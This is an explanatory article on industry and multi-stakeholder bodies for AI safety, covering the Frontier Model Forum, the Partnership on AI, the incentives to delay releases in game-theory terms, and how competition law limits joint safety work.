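# Coordination bodies and joint projects on AI safety strategy

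## What these bodies are and why competitors join them

A coordination body is a standing organisation through which independent organisations work together on AI safety. Its members may be companies that sell competing products, or a mixture of companies, universities, charities and public agencies. Very few of these bodies can order a member to hold back a product. Their staff mostly convene working groups of specialists, who draft guidance on narrow subjects, such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge. The body then publishes the guidance, or circulates it privately if publication would help an attacker. Some bodies also give research grants.

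The best-known coordination body among the leading AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Organisations define the term differently, and the definition determines which developers are invited to join a body or are subject to a rule. For membership, the Forum counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore trail the leader and still qualify, but its model no longer counts once a better one has been widely deployed for a year. Legislators have preferred to use the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026)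 gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. A compute threshold is easier to check than a ranking of capabilities, but a developer who finds a training method that needs less compute can build an equally capable model below it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone and includes specialised models, software agents and robots.

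A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The usual concerns are help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models acting on their own in harmful ways. A framework sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the company must run further tests or add stronger safeguards. Frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Without a shared vocabulary, two companies could both promise to stop at a "high" level of risk and mean different things. Much of the Frontier Model Forum's output concerns how to work out the details of these frameworks. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists briefs on the components of a framework and on thresholds, followed by longer technical reports on testing, safeguards and outside assessment.

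### Kinds of body

The Forum is an *industry body*, meaning its members and funders are companies. Its participants have the advantage of knowing how unreleased systems behave and what a given test costs to run, but none of them has the job of speaking for the people an accident would hurt.

In a *multi-stakeholder body*, civil society and academia take part in decisions alongside companies. The Partnership on AI says in *How We Work* that it has nearly 100 partners from academia, civil society, industry and the media, and that it looks for topics that need the views of both engineers and people at risk of harm from AI. This breadth probably makes companies less candid, because a company has less reason to describe an unpatched weakness to a hundred organisations than to five rivals that share it.

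Members of a *technical standards consortium* contribute engineers, data or models to produce measurement methods and draft standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts one with six task groups. One group writes "zero drafts", early versions of testing standards that private organisations then finalise. A testing standard lets companies compare scores because they measure the same thing, but it does not set out when a company should hold back a model.

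A *self-regulatory organisation* goes further than any of these. It is an industry body that sets rules for its members and can examine and penalise them, usually under a regulator's supervision. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. In frontier AI, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI comes closest. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) that the three companies were planning it in September 2026 and that it would not have government oversight.

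Finally, a government may convene companies and have them sign *a set of promises*. This need not create an organisation with staff or working groups; there may be only signatures and perhaps a later meeting. The White House's AI accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A government can evidently bring in companies that an industry body has not, since neither SpaceX nor Nvidia was a member of the Forum in June 2026.

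Some organisations fit more than one category. China's AI Industry Alliance drafts technical standards, and it also organised Chinese companies to sign a safety commitment, as the World Internet Conference notes.

### Why a company does not simply act alone

A single company can test for longer or hold back a model it considers risky, but if it acts alone, it bears all the disadvantages of its caution and gets only part of the benefit. Some companies do take such steps alone. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in autumn 2026 that Meta had delayed its Muse product for several months to work on safety and security, and added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." Daily Sabah quoted the post in *Meta claims reaching AI 'frontier' with release of 2 new models*. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access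 without waiting for its rivals, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The rest of the benefit from a developer's safety work goes to others. If extra tests prevent a disaster, the public gains, and so do competitors, who escape the lawsuits and hostile legislation that would have followed. Those competitors are *free-riding*, which means they benefit from another developer's safety work without contributing to it. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead starts his case for joint work from this problem in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). He cites a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. All the developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes that defecting serves its own interest.

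However much it spends, a company working alone also cannot have a rival's testers examine its model with a fresh perspective, or get advance warning of an attack that has so far hit only a competitor. Felstead adds that pooling computing power would let smaller developers run tests they could not otherwise afford.

Other motives have little to do with public safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors who extract results from their models, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In this technique, called adversarial distillation, the copier trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, in breach of the provider's terms. This carries a safety risk, because the copy may have the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. But each company also wants to protect its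 product, so this cooperation is poor evidence that they would cooperate on something that reduces their sales.

### A two-company example

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Companies A and B each have a model ready, and each can release it now or delay three months for extra safety tests. A company that delays loses 3 points, which stand for lost sales and staff time, whatever the other company does.

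Suppose that each company's tests make a serious accident less likely, and that an accident with either model would damage both firms. Each set of tests is then worth 2 points to each company, but a company loses 3 points by delaying to run its own. If both delay, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A delays, A gets 2 − 3 = −1, while B gets 2. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Changing one assumption makes this an *assurance game*. If a single untested model on the market is enough to cause the accident, tests are worth 4 points to each company when both run them, and nothing otherwise. Joint delay still gives each company 4 − 3 = 1, but a company that delays alone loses 3 points.

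| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma (A, B) | Assurance game (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Delay | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Delay | Ship | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| Ship | Delay | 2, −1 | 0, −3 |
| Ship | Ship | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, shipping dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. If B delays, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by delaying. If B ships, A gets 0 by shipping and −1 by delaying. B faces the same choice, so both ship and get 0, when each would have got 1 if both had delayed. This happens even if neither is reckless or badly informed.

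In the assurance game, A would rather delay if it were sure B would too, because delaying together is worth 1 to A and shipping is worth 0. But delaying while B ships is worth −3. If A thinks B will delay with probability *p*, delaying is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, so A should delay only when *p* exceeds 75%. Two companies that would both prefer to wait may still ship because each is only 60% confident that the other will wait.

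### What a body can change

A body can supply information, which changes what the companies believe about the payoffs and sometimes changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose a working group develops a shared set of tests that reduces what a company loses by delaying from 3 points to 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company's own tests are worth 2 points to it, so delaying is now its better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears. In the assurance game, the confidence each company needs drops from 75% to 37.5%. Reports of past accidents could have a similar effect by showing that the tests are worth more than the companies had assumed. Information may also weaken the case for delay, since the companies gain nothing by waiting if the shared tests show that a model is harmless.

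A body can also offer assurance, or reason to believe that the other side will do as it promised. In the assurance game, raising each company's confidence from 60% to 80% is enough to produce a joint delay without any penalty. Entry conditions are a modest source of assurance. According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires firms to show that they have safety reviews that may lead them to delay or suspend a deployment. This gives rivals evidence that a member is able to stop, but they still can't be sure it will do so when a competitor is about to launch.

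In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, assurance that a rival will delay gives a company no reason to delay too, and may even tempt it to ship, because it gains most by shipping while the rival delays. Delay can become the better choice when the game repeats, as it does for AI companies, which release new models several times a year. Each could adopt the policy of delaying for as long as the other does and never again after a betrayal. Shipping then earns a company 2 points now and nothing afterwards, while delaying earns it 1 point in every round. If the chance of a further round is always *q*, steady delay is worth 1/(1 − *q*) points on average, which is more than 2 when *q* is above one half. This works only if each company can find out whether the other really ran its tests, and a body with trusted auditors could tell them.

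It also fails if the companies think the race is about to end, because a developer who believes the next model will decide the winner has no later rounds to protect. In its Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI expresses a similar worry about the late stage of development and promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start assisting it.

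Penalties change the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. If every offender is caught, a fine of more than 1 point for shipping untested makes delay the better choice whatever the other company does. If the body catches only half the offenders, the fine must exceed 2 points. The penalty could instead be expulsion or the loss of shared warnings, as long as the company would lose more from it than it gains by shipping. A voluntary body has trouble imposing heavy penalties because members can resign to avoid them. Nor could such a body afford to pay companies to wait. The Forum's operating revenue in its 2025 financial year was $3 million, according to its annual report, whereas Meta said in July 2026 that its AI-related investment might reach $145 billion that year.

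The example leaves out everyone except A and B, which may be its most serious omission. Two companies that delay together can both lose customers to a third that never joined. Daily Sabah also cites a New York Times report that Zuckerberg sped up Muse's launch because of the popularity of Instinct, a young startup. Muse is both a family of models and an app, so this report and Zuckerberg's account of a delay may concern different releases. Still, if the report is right, the pressure came from a firm outside the Forum's small group of developers, and no promise among its members would have relieved it.

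### The main bodies in December 2026

| Body | Founded | Who belongs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Nearly 100 academic, civil-society, industry and media organisations | Recommendations, practical tools, pilot projects |
| China's AI Industry Alliance | 2017 | Chinese technology companies, universities and research institutes | Technical standards, evaluations, a safety commitment for companies |
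| MLCommons | 2020 | Chip makers, AI companies and academics | Benchmarks of computing speed and of model safety |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (as of June 2026) | Issue briefs, technical reports, private information-sharing, research grants |
| NIST AI Consortium | 2023 | Companies, non-profits, state and local governments; more than 280 organisations at its founding | Draft testing standards, measurement methods, documentation templates |
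| Coalition for Secure AI | 2024 | Technology and security companies | Open guidance and tools for securing AI systems |

Information on the Frontier Model Forum's membership comes from *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the executive director's testimony to a US House subcommittee. The Forum had issued 18 briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, according to its *Publications* list.

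The NIST-led consortium's purpose has shifted the most visibly. NIST announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and gave it its present name on 29 May 2026, with a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and the adoption of American AI. NIST presented the change as a step towards carrying out its own technology strategy and cited a 2025 executive order. Some of the safety work continues, including a restarted task group on chemical and biological security. The consortium is open to new members, and existing members can stay without reapplying if they sign an amendment accepting the changes.

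Membership of these bodies overlaps a good deal. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI belong to the NIST consortium, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. They also belong to the Forum, which itself joined the consortium as a founding member in February 2024. Adding up the membership lists would therefore count some developers more than once.

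## Choosing members, funders and decision rules

Before a coordination body starts its first working group, its founders have to decide whom to admit, who pays, who votes and what the body may not do. The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI made very different choices, although they share many companies. In its report on 2025, the Partnership thanks five of the Forum's six members as partners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic). Differences in how the two bodies behave are therefore more likely to come from their design than from the character of their AI companies.

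### Whom to admit

The Frontier Model Forum has three admission criteria. First, a firm must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Second, it must have publicly acknowledged that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a deployment, and that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. Third, it must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and helping fund its safety work for at least three years.

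The capability test is fairly loose, since a company can trail the leader and still qualify. The Forum chose a broad definition of a frontier model to bring in more organisations that could contribute. The safety criterion is therefore more likely to keep a large developer out. But the Forum asks only for documents and procedures and sets no minimum standard for them, so a firm doesn't have to show that its reviews have ever stopped a launch.

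The Frontier Model Forum's membership has grown slowly. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders on 20 May 2024, and the Forum's list of announcements, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no new member since. Perhaps nobody else applied, or perhaps the Forum turned some applicants away. An entry test based on safety tends to exclude the developers with the weakest safety records, whose conduct the others have most reason to worry about. The Forum could admit them if it dropped the test, but rivals and the public could then infer very little about a company from its membership.

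The Partnership on AI is open to almost any kind of organisation. A company or non-profit can apply at any time, but the board must approve each application, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. Its report on 2025 lists about 140 partners, though it gives the number as "nearly 100" elsewhere. The list includes OpenAI, Sony, UNICEF, the Associated Press, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Very few of the partners listed would pass the Forum's capability test. Organisations can also contribute without joining. Anthropic, for example, helped with the Partnership's guidance on releasing large general-purpose models, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI*.

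### Who pays

Members' fees fund the Forum. Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6* reproduces the Forum's first US tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024. The Forum took in $2 million in membership dues that year and spent $1.03 million, about a fifth of it on lawyers. Revenue rose to $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Payments of $500,000 each from four founders in the first year and six members in the second would produce these totals, so a flat fee of about that size is a reasonable guess.

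Such a fee is trivial for companies of this size, though a start-up with a strong model might find it harder to afford. If everyone pays the same, nobody can claim a bigger say for having paid more. The three-year minimum matters more than the amount, because a new body can't hire good people with funding that may end after a year. The Forum's executive director started in October 2023, and its first employee started only in March 2024. Amazon's and Meta's minimum commitments run until May 2027, counted from the day they joined.

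Companies and charitable foundations fund the Partnership on AI. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft gave it multi-year grants at the start, and every for-profit partner now contributes annually. The MacArthur Foundation has given $2.6 million since 2017.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Form under the US tax code | 501(c)(6), a business association | 501(c)(3), a charity |
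| Latest annual revenue | $3.0 million (financial year 2025) | $9.0 million (2024) |
| Who pays | Member companies | Companies 53%, foundations 47% (2025) |
| Administration as a share of spending | 35% to 42% (financial years 2024 and 2025) | 13% (2025) |
| Net assets | $1.0 million (June 2024) | $7.2 million (December 2024) |

The Partnership's larger income has not made it secure. Its tax returns since 2017, collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, show that it raised $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit in each of the next five years, $7.3 million in all. Some of this may be bookkeeping, since American charities generally record a multi-year grant as revenue when the donor promises it, and the spending in later years. But the reserves did shrink, from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million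 at the end of 2023. The Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its return for 2024, shows a surplus of about $650,000. The reserves at the end of that year would have covered roughly ten months of spending.

Companies provide just over half of the Partnership's revenue, which raises concerns about their influence. To limit it, the Partnership takes its main corporate funding only as general support, which a donor cannot tie to a particular project. This stops a company from paying for a report it would like to see, but a company that dislikes a report can still give less the next year. The 47% of revenue that comes from foundations is better protection against that. Being a charity helps the Partnership attract this money, because foundations can give to a charity more easily than to a business association.

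### Who votes

The Frontier Model Forum has a single class of voting members, each of which appoints one director. Its annual report lists six directors, one from each company. Four have jobs in policy or external affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and the policy leads of Google DeepMind and Meta. Microsoft's director is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director from its cloud business. People in these posts can probably approve a publication on their company's behalf, but a promise to hold back a model would presumably need approval from someone more senior. According to the Forum's tax return, each director spent only about an hour a week on it in its first year, so the staff must take much of the initiative.

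No civil-society group or university has a seat on the Forum's board. The Partnership's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations. Its first board had six of each, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in a single seat. The Partnership later changed its rules to let the board grow to 18 over three years and to open the company seats to companies other than the founders (*Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*).

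That second change has moved the board away from the large AI developers. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was its first chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple held the post until 2026. The Partnership on AI then appointed a chair from the BBC's research department and vice-chairs from the bank Capital One and the AI Equity Lab, none of whom works for a frontier developer. A balance between sectors keeps companies from outvoting everyone else, but the company seats can go to firms that aren't AI developers, such as banks. The Partnership is now harder for the big developers to dominate, but its leaders are also further from the people who decide when to release a model.

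Some technical bodies sell membership in tiers instead. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents, has Gold, Silver and Associate members. It reached 305 members in less than a year. The Gold members who joined in autumn 2026 included Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and the Royal Bank of Canada. The Coalition for Secure AI also has sponsor tiers, and leaves the technical work to committees. In such bodies, the more expensive tiers usually come with seats on the governing board, while engineers from any member can join a committee. Selling tiers brings in money and volunteers quickly. It works better for subjects like software security, where most members want much the same thing, than for questions on which the largest sponsors have the most to lose.

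### What the body may not do

The Forum does not lobby. Its founders chose this limit, since lobbying is a legal and normal activity for a 501(c)(6) association in the United States. The limit allows companies that want different laws to work together on testing methods without first agreeing on regulation. It may also make the Forum's technical advice more believable, because officials needn't wonder which bill it is meant to help.

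The ban still allows some policy work. The Forum has published five responses to US government consultations, including one on the national AI Action Plan in March 2025, and its director has testified to Congress. Its members can also lobby separately. But the Forum cannot campaign for a law that would bind developers outside it, which is a real loss if those developers are the reason its members feel unable to slow down.

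As a charity, the Partnership may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support political candidates. More unusually, its directors approve the overall strategy and research programme but may not decide the substance or outcome of a project. The Partnership says this is to prevent directors from dictating results, even when a recommendation goes against the founding companies' profits. The rule binds both halves of the board, so neither a director from Microsoft nor one from the ACLU can suppress or insist on a recommendation about, say, facial recognition.

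### What size does to agreement and secrecy

Small groups reach agreement more easily than large ones. Suppose a body publishes a draft only if every member accepts it, and each member independently has a 95% chance of accepting (an invented figure). The chance of publication is then 0.95^6, or about 74%, with six members, and 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, with 100.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of members. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking a confidential document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six members (1 − 0.99^6) and about 63% with 100 (1 − 0.99^100). This matters for the Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about weaknesses and dangerous capabilities in their models.

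Real members don't decide independently, and six direct competitors may disagree more than these figures suggest. But a body with 100 members can hardly work by unanimous consent. It has to let a board, committee or staff decide for the rest, and members who dislike a decision can accept it or leave.

In return, a broad body gains legitimacy, meaning that people outside the companies have reason to accept its recommendations as fairly made. When six developers publish a safety threshold, a sceptic can object that they chose the one that would constrain them least. That objection is weaker if civil-society groups helped set the threshold and could have rejected it. Legitimacy also helps legislators looking for a text to copy, who take less political risk with one that the ACLU helped write.

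Each body borrows something from the other's design. The Forum invites outside biosafety experts to working group meetings every two months, and the Partnership does much of its detailed work in small steering committees. These arrangements add expertise and speed. They do less for legitimacy, because an adviser without a vote can object to a text but can't block it.

### Access Now's resignation

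Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year. When it joined, it wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped the Partnership would help create and enforce ways of holding developers accountable. In the same piece, it called ethical principles only a first step, to be followed by binding safeguards.

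Access Now gave several reasons in its resignation letter. It saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. Members' views also differed so radically that the joint publications were of little use to an organisation with firm positions of its own. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership's publications could never align with that position.

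The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that changing an industry's practice takes time and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. Lyons said corporate members were already making some different choices. One example was Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in a contest to detect deepfakes. Another came from work on fairness, but Lyons declined to name the companies. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership judges case by case where it can have the most impact and is not always best placed to take a position.

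This is weak evidence of influence. A company can enter a contest without changing a product, and nobody outside can check a change at an unnamed firm. Lyons's point about time was fair, though, and Access Now made different kinds of complaints. A body could address the complaint about consultation by requiring companies to answer civil society's comments in writing, but such a rule would not have produced a ban on facial recognition. According to VentureBeat, the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members, had led or supported bans, while two other members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology.

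The Partnership did take a firm position on another issue, opposing the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. This may be because its largest corporate members had less to lose on that issue. If so, a broad body will tend to take its firmest positions where its members' products are not at stake.

Access Now felt marginal even though non-profit, civic and human-rights groups made up more than half of the Partnership's membership in 2020, and non-profits had held half the board seats from the beginning. Other groups may have felt the same. VentureBeat also counted Amnesty, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch among the members in 2020, and none of them is on the Partnership's list for 2025. But organisations leave such bodies for many reasons, including a shortage of staff to send to meetings, so these absences are at most a hint. The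 ACLU and the research institute Data & Society have stayed.

### What older initiatives achieved

Other industries tried the multi-stakeholder design long before AI companies did. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 initiatives in which companies and civil society jointly govern international standards. To be included, an initiative had to have more than one kind of stakeholder on its main decision-making body and set standards that affected human rights and that members had to follow in more than one country. The 40 include Fairtrade International and the Forest Stewardship Council. Most deal with farming, forestry, fishing, mining or energy, and only one, the Global Network Initiative, is specific to technology.

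The research began in 2010 at Harvard Law School. MSI Integrity interviewed hundreds of people, including the initiatives' staff and the workers and communities the initiatives are supposed to protect. It analysed more than 1,500 pages of rules and procedures, observed meetings, and invited all 40 initiatives to correct its data. It judged them mostly on what they disclose publicly, because it didn't have the resources to measure the effects of all 40.

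It found that the initiatives were useful places for companies and their critics to learn and build trust, but that they had failed to hold companies to account or protect people from abuse. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effect on the people concerned. Eighteen initiatives could discipline members, and 11 of those published the names of members they had suspended or expelled. Most did not require any unannounced audits. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives examined more closely, only one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

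MSI Integrity traces much of this to who sits on the boards and how they decide. Among the initiatives that disclose who sits on their main decision-making body, 98% include both industry and civil society, but only 13% include people from the affected groups, such as farm workers. Civil-society groups have to win majority or consensus support for any reform. On an evenly divided board of 12, a new rule needs seven votes, so six company directors who vote together can stop it. The civil-society directors can block changes too, but the side content with the present rules gains more from a deadlock. Delay is also harder on a small charity than on a multinational, because each further round of meetings takes up a larger share of its staff.

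Bennett Freeman disputed the verdict in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*. Freeman led the creation of one of the 40 initiatives, co-founded another and sat on the early boards of two more, so this is an insider's defence, though a well-informed one. Freeman argues that the initiatives are too varied to judge as a group, and that their founders meant them to supplement governments where governments could not or would not act. On this view, MSI Integrity faults them for failing to meet a goal they never set. Freeman also points out that they have procedures requiring members to show the other stakeholders what they have done. But Freeman concedes that direct benefits are hard to demonstrate, and finds design faults in all four of the initiatives Freeman helped to found or run, such as the absence of trade unions from the board of the Fair Labor Association.

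The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, since MSI Integrity also wants governments to regulate alongside such initiatives. They disagree mainly on whether the existing bodies are worth repairing. Settling that would take a comparison of workers' conditions in similar firms inside and outside an initiative, which neither side has.

The Partnership on AI would have fallen outside the study's sample because it makes recommendations and does not set binding standards, but MSI Integrity expects most of the lessons to carry over with some adjustment. The Partnership's convening and drafting are close to what the study found such initiatives do well. Holding companies to account would be harder for the Partnership than for the 40 initiatives in the study, which all had standards that members were supposed to follow. The study does not show that founders should leave civil society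 out, because MSI Integrity did not compare the 40 initiatives with bodies run by industry alone, which might have done worse.

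## What competition law lets rivals do together

A coordination body has to work out what its members may lawfully agree on. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, restricts agreements between rivals to produce less, fix the terms they offer or keep another firm out of the market, and a good motive does not make such an agreement lawful. Safety projects can come close to all of these. Developers that jointly postpone a risky model are supplying less, and a shared safety standard may shut out a smaller competitor that can't meet it.

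Felstead explains that in the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law in civil cases, and the Justice Department can also prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue too, as can businesses and consumers, who may recover three times what they lost. So even a friendly government can't promise companies that nobody will take them to court.

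### Agreements that courts condemn and agreements they weigh

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Judges treat some kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, without asking what harm they did or why the companies made them. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output usually fall into this group. Judges assess most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

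The choice between these two tests often decides the case. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court considers a bare restriction of output. Joint safety work has a better chance under the rule of reason, but courts applying that test don't look only at whether the public is safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself was harmful. One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably stops agencies from weighing other kinds of benefits against harm to competition. Developers would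 probably do better to argue that their project gives customers a more reliable product than that it makes the world safer.

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. A company that delays a model on its own judgement does not violate it, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. This leaves some room for the strategy in the two-company example, in which each developer delays for as long as the other does. But each company would need a promise from the other to be confident enough to wait, and a mutual promise is the kind of agreement a plaintiff has to prove.

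The equivalent rule in the European Union is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", in which rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. A recommendation from an industry body can therefore come under the rule even if no member signs anything. Some agreements are unlawful by *object*, because they restrict competition by their nature, and others only if they have that *effect*, a division that roughly matches the American one. Unlike US law, Article 101 allows companies to defend any agreement, including one that restricts competition by object. They must prove that it brings technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that it restricts competition no more than necessary, and that enough competition remains. Companies that agreed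 to delay a product could therefore defend the agreement, though they would have trouble proving that the delay brought technical or economic progress.

### What Felstead finds risky

Felstead examines direct cooperation between AI developers, as opposed to work through a body like the Forum, and lists seven forms of it:

- testing each other's models
- sharing reports of incidents
- exchanging safety methods
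- pooling computing power
- building models jointly for safety evaluation
- setting technical standards
- pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold

Felstead expects most of these to survive a challenge, because courts would probably apply the rule of reason. Testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together seem the least likely to cause serious trouble. The main danger is that companies will add commercial terms to such projects. Two developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models, so that both could afford the safety work. They might also avoid duplication by leaving business customers to one of them and consumers to the other. Both agreements would probably be illegal per se, whatever the companies did with the money.

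Felstead worries most about the pause. The paper examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and then other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and the legal risk depends heavily on which one developers choose.

| Version | What developers commit to | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
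|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to pause after a failed test | Considerable; a court may find it illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, to pause when it reports a failure at any developer | Resembles a restriction of output, but an independent auditor and objective tests might earn it the rule of reason |
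| Pausing requirement | Obeying a law or regulation | None |

Using a shared auditor helps less than one might expect, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work. The developers sign nothing with each other, but they all know this when they sign with the auditor. Felstead finds a similar problem in OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with another project and assist it. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but it can assist a rival only if the rival agrees.

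### Four cases

Suppose company A finds a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, that also works on company B's model. A sends B the prompt and a filter that blocks it. Neither company has promised anything about what it will sell, and each decides for itself how to respond. The exchange would almost certainly pass the rule of reason. It also resembles the sharing of technical threat data that the Justice Department and the FTC approved for cybersecurity in a 2014 policy statement. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that statement separates threat data from competitively sensitive information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. A would create a problem if it added that it was holding back its next model until March to fix the weakness, because B could then plan its own launch around A's. In Europe such a message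 might be enough for a case, since the authorities there can act on an exchange of information without showing a formal agreement, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

Agreeing on a common test method is also fairly safe. Six developers might write and publish a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and leave each company to decide what to do with the result. US law gives joint research and testing some statutory protection. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard is generally acceptable if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it and everyone can use it on fair terms. The legal risk is greater if the developers also agree on what a company must do when its model fails, because they are then deciding together which products reach the market.

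Rivals would also risk breaking competition law if they agreed to do no more testing than the common method requires. Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler were entitled to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law demanded. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for that agreement. A safety standard should therefore be a minimum that any member is free to exceed.

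A *certificate that a competitor cannot obtain* is harder to judge. Five large developers might create a safety certificate that big customers start to insist on, and a start-up might apply and fail. If its model gave dangerous answers on a published test that the members' own models had to pass, the certificate has worked as intended and the start-up has a weak case. But if it failed because the rules require a testing team of 50 people, or because only members can see the test, the certificate protects the members from a competitor without clearly protecting anyone else. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter article on AI and antitrust, makes the general point that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a rival's model can clear it.

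The US Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A manufacturer said that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval after subjective tests that its competitors influenced. Gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Court allowed the manufacturer's case to go ahead. A court today would probably ask how much of the market the certificate's backers control, whether customers can buy uncertified models, and whether each requirement has a safety reason. The body can prepare for these questions by opening the test to non-members at cost, having an independent assessor apply it, and giving failed applicants written reasons and an appeal.

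A joint promise to delay releases by three months carries by far the most legal risk of the four cases. It has the features of a per se offence, because two rivals would be agreeing to reduce output for a time. The companies' best defence would be to present the delay as part of a larger joint project. Under their 2000 guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC applied the rule of reason to a restriction that was reasonably necessary to a productive collaboration, even if it would otherwise have been illegal per se. A and B would have to show that they were testing together during those months, that the tests needed the full three months, and that the tests would have been less useful if either company had released early.

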